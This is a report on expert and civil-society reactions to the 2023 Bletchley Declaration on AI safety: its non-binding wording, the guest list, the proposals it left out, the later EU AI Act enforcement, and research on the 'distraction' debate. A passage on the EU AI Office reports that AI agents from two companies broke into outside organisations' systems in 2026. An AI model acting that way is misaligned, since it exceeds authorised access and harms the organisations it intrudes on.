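# How civil society and experts judged the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

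## What the Declaration says and who was at the summit

The Bletchley Declaration is a short political statement on the safety of artificial intelligence. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit. The British government, led by Rishi Sunak, hosted the two-day summit at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site in Milton Keynes. The Declaration's best-known sentence is a warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

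Civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as NGOs, trade unions, campaign groups and professional bodies, judged the event quickly, in some cases before it began. So did academics and AI safety groups. Many of their verdicts combine judgments of the meeting, the Declaration's text and the new projects that Britain launched on the second day. Complaints about the guest list are not evidence about the text, and the Declaration does not mention the projects.

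### The text in order

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) is a little over a thousand words long and starts with the opportunities AI offers. The countries affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and list the uses they hope for, including health, education, clean energy and biodiversity.

The countries next note that AI systems are already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice, and that they pose significant risks there. People in this debate use the term "present-day harms" for damage from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance or automated dismissal. The countries list issues that need attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and regulation. They call all of them "critically important" and affirm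 "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They "welcome" the efforts of other forums but promise no work of their own in this passage.

That division of labour was deliberate. The UK Government's scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether to individuals or nations. But it limits the summit to misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It describes misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as best left to domestic policy and existing international processes.

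The fourth paragraph of the Declaration covers frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The definition changes as the technology advances, so a model that counted as frontier in November 2023 no longer does. The countries also include some narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few, where its capabilities could cause harm. People may deliberately misuse these systems, or the systems may behave in ways their makers did not intend, which researchers call an alignment problem. The countries are especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

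The next sentence, on catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", is the strongest in the text. The countries do not mention human extinction or use the term "existential risk", which covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human control. They end the paragraph by affirming that a deeper understanding of these risks, and of how to address them, is "especially urgent". Here they are calling for study, not limiting what companies may build.

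The wording on international cooperation is slightly firmer. The countries "resolve" to work together and to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their wording on regulation is much looser. They recognise that countries "should consider the importance of" an approach that is proportionate and favours innovation.

Later readers quote the Declaration's passage on companies most selectively. The countries affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluations. In the next sentence they "encourage" all relevant actors to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A developer that tested nothing and published nothing would go against these statements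 but would not break any rule the countries had made.

The Declaration then sets out a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common body of scientific evidence about them. The second is for each country to build its own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate", with more transparency from developers, better testing tools and more expertise inside government. The countries also resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to sustain a global dialogue. The Declaration ends with the line "We look forward to meeting again in 2024."

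The Declaration uses "resolve" four times, always for what governments will do with one another: cooperate, fund or support research, and keep talking. It is the only verb in the document that commits them to an action. "Affirm" commits them to a view that critics and companies can later remind them of, while "welcome", "note", "recognise" and "encourage" commit them to very little. "As appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice, and in each case the governments themselves decide what is appropriate.

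### Why the text creates no legal duty

*Treaties* (2010), from the House of Commons Information Office, quotes the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". The Declaration is a written agreement between states, but it is not governed by international law, and its vocabulary is the best evidence of that.

A table in a Council of Europe presentation compares the language of treaties with that of non-binding instruments. Treaties use "shall", "undertake", "obligations" and "enter into force", while non-binding texts use "will", "decide", "commitments" and "come into effect". The Declaration contains none of the four treaty terms. It also has no ratification procedure and no body to settle disputes.

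The UK Parliament's guide to procedure describes such instruments as making "political not legal commitments", and adds that these can still be significant. A government that ignored the Declaration would at most damage its own reputation. The Declaration contains no binding rules, meaning duties that a state or a court can enforce, for governments or for companies.

### Who agreed it

The list at the end of the Declaration names 28 countries and the European Union, so some accounts give 28 signatories and others 29. A note under the list defines "countries" to include international organisations acting within their own powers.

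New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. Judith Collins, the minister responsible, called it "an important international agreement" in the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. New Zealand had been on the summit's guest list a year earlier but was not among the original parties. Chile was a party despite not being on the list.

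The mix of countries was unusual for AI diplomacy. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank counted nine participants that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recounts that China declined to sign the declaration of the next summit, in Seoul, and then signed the one in Paris.

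### What else came out of the summit

Britain launched the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their safety. Its first task was to have evaluations ready for the next generation of models. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The countries present also backed a State of the Science report, now called the International AI Safety Report. It is an expert review of frontier AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.

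A smaller group produced the 2 November statement on safety testing. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China did not take part. Ministers later described the result in firmer terms than the participants had. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government reported "a joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after release. In the statement, the participants said that such tests "should" take place, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the capacity to run them.

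The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". It also records a suggestion that developers might in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The participants left both ideas to later summits.

South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, fulfilling the promise in the Declaration's last line to meet again that year. France held its summit in February 2025, later than planned.

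### Who was in the room

Sources put attendance at either about 100 or about 150, but the two figures measure different things. The lower figure is the number planned before the summit. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, gave it in early October and expected a rough split between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. The minister Paul Scully repeated the figure in a written answer of 23 October, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces.

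The higher figure comes from the Chair's Summary, which the government published as the summit closed. The Chair's Summary puts attendance over the two days at "approximately 150 representatives" from governments, industry, academia and civil society combined.

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list of 31 October names organisations rather than people. It has 120 entries besides the UK: 27 governments, 7 multilateral bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 entries under academia and civil society. Those entries alone exceeded the original cap, and 150 people is little more than one per organisation.

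The 46 organisations under this heading include many that are not campaign groups. At least 17 are universities or parts of universities. Others are national academies, think tanks, a state research funder and a philanthropic foundation, but no trade union is on the list. Groups concerned with the extreme risks of AI attended, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, as did some of the best-known critics of present-day harms, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

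On the industry side, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 organisations had their headquarters in the United States. The strong presence of companies at the meeting added to concern about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to regulate them in their own interest.

It remains unclear how the government chose among civil society groups. The scope paper refers to people "who have already done thinking in this area", and Scully added that officials had weighed national security in deciding whom to invite. Two weeks before the summit, the science department told Byline Times, which had asked for the guest list, that it did not confirm attendees so far in advance (*Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit*, 2023). In late November another minister, Saqib Bhatti, said those who came had "an important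 stake" in safe frontier AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). None of these statements gives a criterion that a rejected organisation could have checked itself against. In January 2024, Bhatti was still promising a more detailed list of attendees "in due course" (StreetGuide, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* for a more formal system than leaving invitations to the host. It would have agreed criteria for a core group of countries and a second, more open track.

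The civil society representatives who did get in had a real part in the discussions. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme for the first day had eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. One dealt with harms to society such as bias and election disruption. According to Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, the non-profit's head chaired the session on national policymakers. On the second day, Sunak convened a much smaller, select group of governments, companies and experts. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke there as a civil society representative and published her speech as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

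The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that 24 events were held beforehand for everyone else, some with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and that ministers attended most of them. Frank reports that during the summit itself, most of the civil society organisations in town gathered at the British Library instead.

### The order of events

Two civil society statements from that week are easy to confuse, partly because the press called both open letters. The first came out before the Declaration, so its signatories were judging the plans for the summit. The second is titled "Post-Summit", but its signatories issued it halfway through the meeting and did not mention the Declaration.

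- **30 October 2023.** More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners publish an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group coordinated it, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. Not all the signatories were outsiders: Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed, and both had places at Bletchley Park.
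- **31 October.** The government updates its list of confirmed organisations.
- **1 November.** The summit opens and Britain publishes the Declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported for Reuters. The same day, twelve participants issue the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which asks for enforceable regulation. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* places it after the Declaration and attributes it to 11 organisations. The signatories are in fact seven organisations and five individuals.
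- **2 November.** The smaller leaders' session takes place. The government publishes the testing statement, the plan for the State of the Science report and the Chair's Summary, and launches the Institute.
- **3 November.** The government publishes summaries of the second day's roundtables, the last of the summit papers that week.

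## Praise for recognising frontier risk, and criticism that nothing was binding

Many people who reacted to the Declaration considered both whether governments had named the right danger and whether they had committed themselves to doing anything about it. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called the consensus on AI's security risks "probably the most important achievement" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, which covers the summit. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, which covers the text itself, he complained that governments were "continuing down the road of voluntary regulation", which he thought very likely to be insufficient.

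### Whether governments had named the right danger

AI safety researchers mostly welcomed the declaration. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, called it "an important step forward". He took the text as proof of an international consensus that frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm if developers neglect safety. He also liked its call for developers to be open about how they monitor dangerous capabilities. But six leading companies had published safety policies the week before, and his team had found that they lacked key detail. He wanted academics, civil society and governments to oversee such policies, and said the test would be whether countries cooperated on concrete steps.

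The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, credited the governments with recognising both short-term and long-term risks. Its newsletter, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, also noted that they had set an agenda without "concrete policy goals".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that organised the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, set out before the summit what would count as success. In *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), its head, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, and his colleague Anthony Aguirre asked for a shared understanding of how severe and urgent the risks are, an acceptance that the problem is global, and support for "urgent government intervention, including hard law where appropriate". The Declaration comes close to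 meeting the first request and meets the second, but it contains nothing on hard law.

Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The phrase appeared in the declaration, which both the United States and China accepted. Some safety commentators would have preferred "existential" but thought "catastrophic" was about as strong a word as such a mixed group of countries could be expected to accept.

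ControlAI, a campaign group formed a few weeks earlier with the summit in mind, disagreed. It objected that the countries had not mentioned extinction, and that Sunak had dropped the subject from his closing speech after raising it beforehand. The group had also campaigned against "responsible scaling policies", in which a company sets its own rules for the safeguards it will add as its models grow more capable, and which it saw as permission to keep building. On its web page *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI takes credit for keeping an endorsement of these policies out of the Declaration.

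The term is indeed absent, but ControlAI's victory concerned only the wording. The passage that pleased Ó hÉigeartaigh, on openness about dangerous capabilities, covers much of what a scaling policy contains. The victory was also brief. At the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, according to PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits*.

Other academics were glad that the countries had left extinction out of the declaration. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the move away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, hoped the text's breadth was a tacit admission that the existential framing had been "unduly restrictive".

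### Why China's agreement counted for so much

Tasioulas suggested that the summit's biggest achievement was bringing China into the discussion, because global regulation of AI would mean little without it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed, and added in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that shutting China out would not have slowed its AI development. Trager credited Britain with creating a forum broader than the G7. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told reporters that China's presence meant the conversation would be "truly global", according to Computer Weekly.

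A sceptical commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that agreement with China on AI was not new. All 193 UNESCO member states had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The point is fair, but that recommendation came a year before ChatGPT and covered AI ethics in general, while at Bletchley China endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

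China's agreement at Bletchley was limited to a description of the problem. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, quoted the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, as saying that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries. China then stayed out of both the testing statement and the Seoul declaration.

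### Principles without duties

Trager based his criticism of the text largely on the verb "encourage", which he rightly took as confirmation that regulation would stay voluntary. He also pointed out that the countries "resolve to work together" without explaining how.

Others made the same complaint. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey welcomed the Declaration but told the Science Media Centre that it "falls short of binding arrangements" to control the kind of AI that companies develop. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, thought the countries had left "rather unspecified" who would do what, and guessed that the most concrete steps would come from the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation.

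The harshest phrase came from the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who told the University of Oxford that the summit would have failed if all that remained was "a toothless and vague declaration" and some nice photographs. Véliz said it would have succeeded if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, which the later summits have not produced. Véliz also rejected the praise for naming the danger, because everyone already knew AI was risky: "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress." This argument understates the importance of the agreement with China, since rival governments will not necessarily sign a statement just because researchers believe it.

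Keegan McBride, also at Oxford, thought the summit had failed as a British bid for leadership. The G7 had its own AI process, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. McBride thought the Declaration was "unlikely to amount to much". The Lowy Institute commentary called it "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes".

A small group from PauseAI, which wants governments to halt frontier development, stood outside the gates on 1 November. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) praised Britain for taking the lead but complained of a lack of urgency. It wanted regulation to start before a company trains a model, because a dangerous capability is hard to contain once it exists. The countries favoured testing, which takes place after a model has been trained.

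Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, thought governments had gone too far. He described the summit and the American executive order together as a lobbying triumph for the largest AI companies, because "requiring government approval" before release would keep small competitors out. This is a form of the regulatory capture argument, but neither the order nor the Declaration required approval. The order obliged companies to report to the government, and the Declaration placed no obligations on them.

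### What FLI and the scientists had asked for

FLI's September recommendations included a draft declaration, so its differences from the Bletchley Declaration can be identified item by item. The right-hand column follows the UK Government's published text.

| FLI's draft, September 2023 | The Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reducing potentially catastrophic risks "must become a global priority" | Similar on the danger; what is "especially urgent" is understanding the risks and how to address them |
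| Meetings every six months | A plan to meet again in 2024 |
| More public funding for safety research | Support for a research network, with no sum |
| Mandatory independent audits before deployment | A "particularly strong responsibility" on developers, including for testing; no audits |
| Monitoring of organisations with large concentrations of computing power | Nothing |
| Limits on open-source release above certain capability thresholds | Nothing |
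| Liability law adapted to AI | Nothing |
| A working group to design a global agency | Nothing; cooperation through existing forums and future summits |

FLI and the governments largely agreed about the danger, but the Declaration contains none of the measures that would have put a duty on a company. The Seoul summit followed Bletchley by a little over six months, but the French summit came late and, as PauseAI noted, without "Safety" in its name.

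In November, FLI was asking for a political promise to make binding rules, not for a treaty. Under its draft, the participating countries would have agreed to write national strategies containing these measures, and each would then have had to pass its own laws.

A group of scientists had asked for more in a statement from an October meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. Its 19 signatories include Tegmark and four people at Chinese institutions.

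The signatories recommended that governments require developers to register every model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and submit frontier models to independent audits. They wanted "red lines" that an AI system must never cross, with immediate shutdown of every copy of any system that did. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would stay within these limits. The signatories also called on leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

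The Center for Human-Compatible AI released the statement on 31 October, so the signatories were not responding to the Declaration. Meyer later wrote, citing the Financial Times, that several Chinese academics at the summit had backed stricter measures than those in the Declaration or in Biden's order.

The statement is also weak evidence that the governments could have agreed on a stronger word than "catastrophic". Its signatories, who included some senior Chinese scientists, wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", using a term the governments avoided. But these scientists were not speaking for Beijing, and Chinese negotiators might not have accepted the term.

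### Whether a binding text was on offer

Martin gave the best-known reply to this criticism. He argued that critics were comparing Bletchley with a better summit, when "the alternative was nothing at all". A generation earlier, governments and companies had let the internet grow without any such conversation about security, which led to cyberattacks. Martin thought Bletchley was closer to a conference, and that the word "summit" had misled people, because Europeans in particular associate it with exhausted leaders haggling over a legal text until four in the morning.

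There is good evidence that nobody had planned a binding text. Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives, had said beforehand that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting, which PauseAI complained about at the time. TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reports that officials "did not attempt" to agree enforceable rules. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and had been among the most vocal about existential risk, told TIME that Britain had done "something really phenomenal" and that Bletchley was a place for groundwork. A treaty in two days was never realistic, and people who fault the Declaration for not being one are judging it by a standard its drafters did not try to meet.

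But Martin's reply leaves out the middle option that FLI had proposed in writing, in which governments could have promised in a non-binding text to introduce mandatory audits at home. Sunak did not want to make that promise even for Britain. He argued that it was too early to legislate, a position that Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised in the University of Oxford comments. It is unknown whether Washington or Beijing would have agreed, but the lack of binding rules was at least partly the host's preference.

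"Nothing at all" also describes that autumn poorly, because the American order had just been signed and the AI Act was in its final negotiations. Martin anticipated this objection and suggested that the summit had acted as a "forcing function" on the Americans, who issued their order on its eve. The timing fits, but he offered no other evidence. His argument is strongest for the narrower claim that, without Bletchley, the United States and China would probably not have discussed frontier risk together at any meeting that autumn.

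### What became of the American and European rules

Trager and Véliz both thought Biden's executive order was better than the Declaration. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to require companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. These requirements were binding, unlike anything in the Declaration, but the next president could cancel them without asking Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

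The AI Act has lasted longer, though Cristianini's bet on it was risky. In the week after the summit, the Center for AI Safety reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed any regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and that the entire law might be in jeopardy. The EU published the Act in July 2024 with a chapter on these models. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025 and their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

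Much of the rest of the Act is late. The EU amended it in 2026, in part because technical standards were not ready. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that the EU had only given itself more time. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declared the Act "fully enforced" and said that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Calling the Act fully enforced was reasonable for general-purpose models but premature for the Act as a whole.

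The Commission has begun to use its powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations that summer. The two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Declaration would have given governments no way to demand more, because it only "encouraged" disclosure. Legal experts still dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

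### How the demands have hardened

The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reported that 25 leading AI scientists had argued in *Science*, just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, that governments had done too little since Bletchley. The Paris summit of February 2025 disappointed safety groups further. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described a turn to "boosterism".

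In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Ditchley signatories had already proposed red lines in October 2023, but mainly as a matter for domestic regulation. The 2025 signatories wanted an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

In September 2023, FLI asked for audits and monitoring, which would have let companies continue under supervision. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to stay until there was broad scientific consensus that companies could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. PauseAI had demanded a ban on superintelligence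 outside Bletchley Park two years earlier, when it was a fringe position even among people worried about AI.

ControlAI has asked British parliamentarians to back binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 who had done so by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and those in the House of Commons made up about 7% of its members. In the United States, FLI's Ben Cumming told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Both had endorsed a declaration of priorities that included keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. The newspaper also reported that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public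 ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships.

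## Whether it neglected the harms AI already causes

Jobs and daily life were also the main concern of the open letter that campaigners sent to Sunak on 30 October 2023. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. According to the TUC, the signatories included the main American, European and international union confederations, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, and members of the House of Lords. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* names two signatories who had held official advisory posts: Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council, and the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence.

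The signatories objected to the summit's subject as well as its guest list. They called it a "closed door event" and thought it focused too much on the remote existential risks of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They argued that AI was already harming millions of people, for example when an algorithm fired them or a lender profiled them unfairly by identity or postcode. They also cited biometric surveillance, discredited methods of predicting crime, and a few large companies squeezing out artists and small businesses.

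The communiqué of 1 November came from people inside the summit and is milder. Its signatories did not ask governments to stop discussing frontier risk. One of them was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the dispute did not simply divide people who worry about the future from people who worry about the present. Britain's four national academies similarly wanted governments to deal with existential risk as well as the immediate effects on people's lives and livelihoods. They said so in a joint statement, which the Royal Academy of Engineering published after the summit.

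### The case for regulating present-day harms

The communiqué's signatories started from the premise that AI already harms people. Employers use it to manage workers' pay and conditions, and public bodies use it to decide who gets benefits. Nobody prominent in the debate denied this premise, and the countries accepted in the Declaration that AI poses significant risks in daily life.

The signatories then argued that governments already have the tools to act and a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy, security and competition. They wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, then add independent testing, legal liability, ways for people to obtain redress, and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute likewise told the University of Oxford that the summit was in effect ignoring ten years of research on technical and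 policy solutions. However, the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that any particular remedy works, and the communiqué gives no example of an AI rule that had reduced a harm.

The signatories cited other industries to support their claim that enforceable rules work better than voluntary ones. Medicines, cars and aircraft are subject to mandatory safety rules, and companies in those industries still innovate. The comparison counters the objection that regulation kills innovation, but it is less helpful on how to write the rules, because a crash is easier to recognise than a biased hiring decision.

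The signatories also argued that institutions built to deal with current problems would prepare society for future ones. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), two researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, had made a version of this argument before the summit. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, they wrote that the choice between them "need not be a zero-sum game", since testing before release and greater accountability for developers would help with many kinds of risk. The EU's AI Act gives the argument some support, because it covers both recruitment software and the most capable models. But an auditor who can find bias in a benefits system cannot necessarily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

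The most disputed premise is that a focus on frontier AI draws attention away from present-day harms. The communiqué contains only a weak form of this premise, that the need for more research "should not prevent us from taking practical steps". Alexandra Reeve Givens, whose Center for Democracy & Technology signed the communiqué, was more direct in Scientific American, where she worried that the summit's narrow focus "might distract from the urgent need" to address AI's existing effects on people's rights.

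### Whether the Declaration ignored these harms

The countries did address existing harms, so "ignored" is too strong. They called issues such as fairness and privacy "critically important" and resolved to promote cooperation on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", although only through existing forums and other initiatives. But the two-part agenda at the end of the Declaration is "for addressing frontier AI risk", and there is no equivalent for the other harms. The countries also don't mention any of the open letter's examples, and the words "workers", "surveillance", "policing" and "discrimination" do not appear.

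Experts disagreed about whether the declaration neglected the harms AI already causes. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that she was worried by the "continued emphasis on frontier models" when AI systems from the previous ten years were already doing real harm. In the same set of comments, Rashik Parmar, who heads BCS, the professional body for IT, welcomed the focus on problems that exist today, particularly disinformation. Faisal was glad that the emphasis had moved away from existential risk. Tasioulas thought the countries had stretched the word "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

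These readers mostly agreed about priorities. Parmar and Faisal were no keener than Simperl to focus on existential risk. They seem to have disagreed because they gave weight to different parts of the document. Its opening paragraphs are broad, as Tasioulas said, but the agenda is as narrow as Simperl feared. Parmar's example, disinformation, also favoured the declaration, because it is one of the few present-day harms that the countries connected to frontier AI, warning that the most capable models might amplify it. Someone mainly concerned about automated dismissal would have found much less to like.

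In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, Amnesty International's David Nolan and Hajira Maryam welcomed the declaration's references to human rights but called them "lip service". They correctly pointed out that the countries did not mention their existing obligations under international human rights law.

The organisers argued that other bodies were already dealing with these harms. The UK Government's introduction to the summit lists the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process as forums whose work the summit should not duplicate. This division of work is reasonable if governments support the other forums. But Nolan and Maryam wrote that Britain and the United States were pushing to leave the private sector out of the binding convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe was drafting.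 If so, Britain was relying on the Council of Europe to deal with present-day harms while trying to weaken its convention.

### Whether frontier risk is a distraction

The claim that focusing on long-term risk distracts from present harms is causal, so it can be tested against evidence. Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, made a strong version of it the day before the summit. According to Computer Weekly, she argued that talk of extinction has no scientific basis and is a smokescreen that lets companies evade responsibility. Lulu Shi, a lecturer at Oxford, called the focus on long-term risk "dangerous" because it draws attention away from harms such as surveillance, which fall on already marginalised groups.

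Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the first half of 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split equally between Britain and the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not tone.

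Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing. "Not significant" means the result did not pass the usual statistical threshold after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
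|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

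The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the distraction claim, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. It doesn't settle the question for Bletchley, because Givens was worried about policymakers and companies. A member of the public can worry about both kinds of harm without worrying less about either, but a ministry has a limited number of officials and a parliament has limited time for legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and concludes that the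 experiments do not show what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

There is less evidence about governments. A philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), breaks the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms into steps and finds the causal ones doubtful. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from current harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then led to the worry about existential risk. But it concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract governments from present-day harms.

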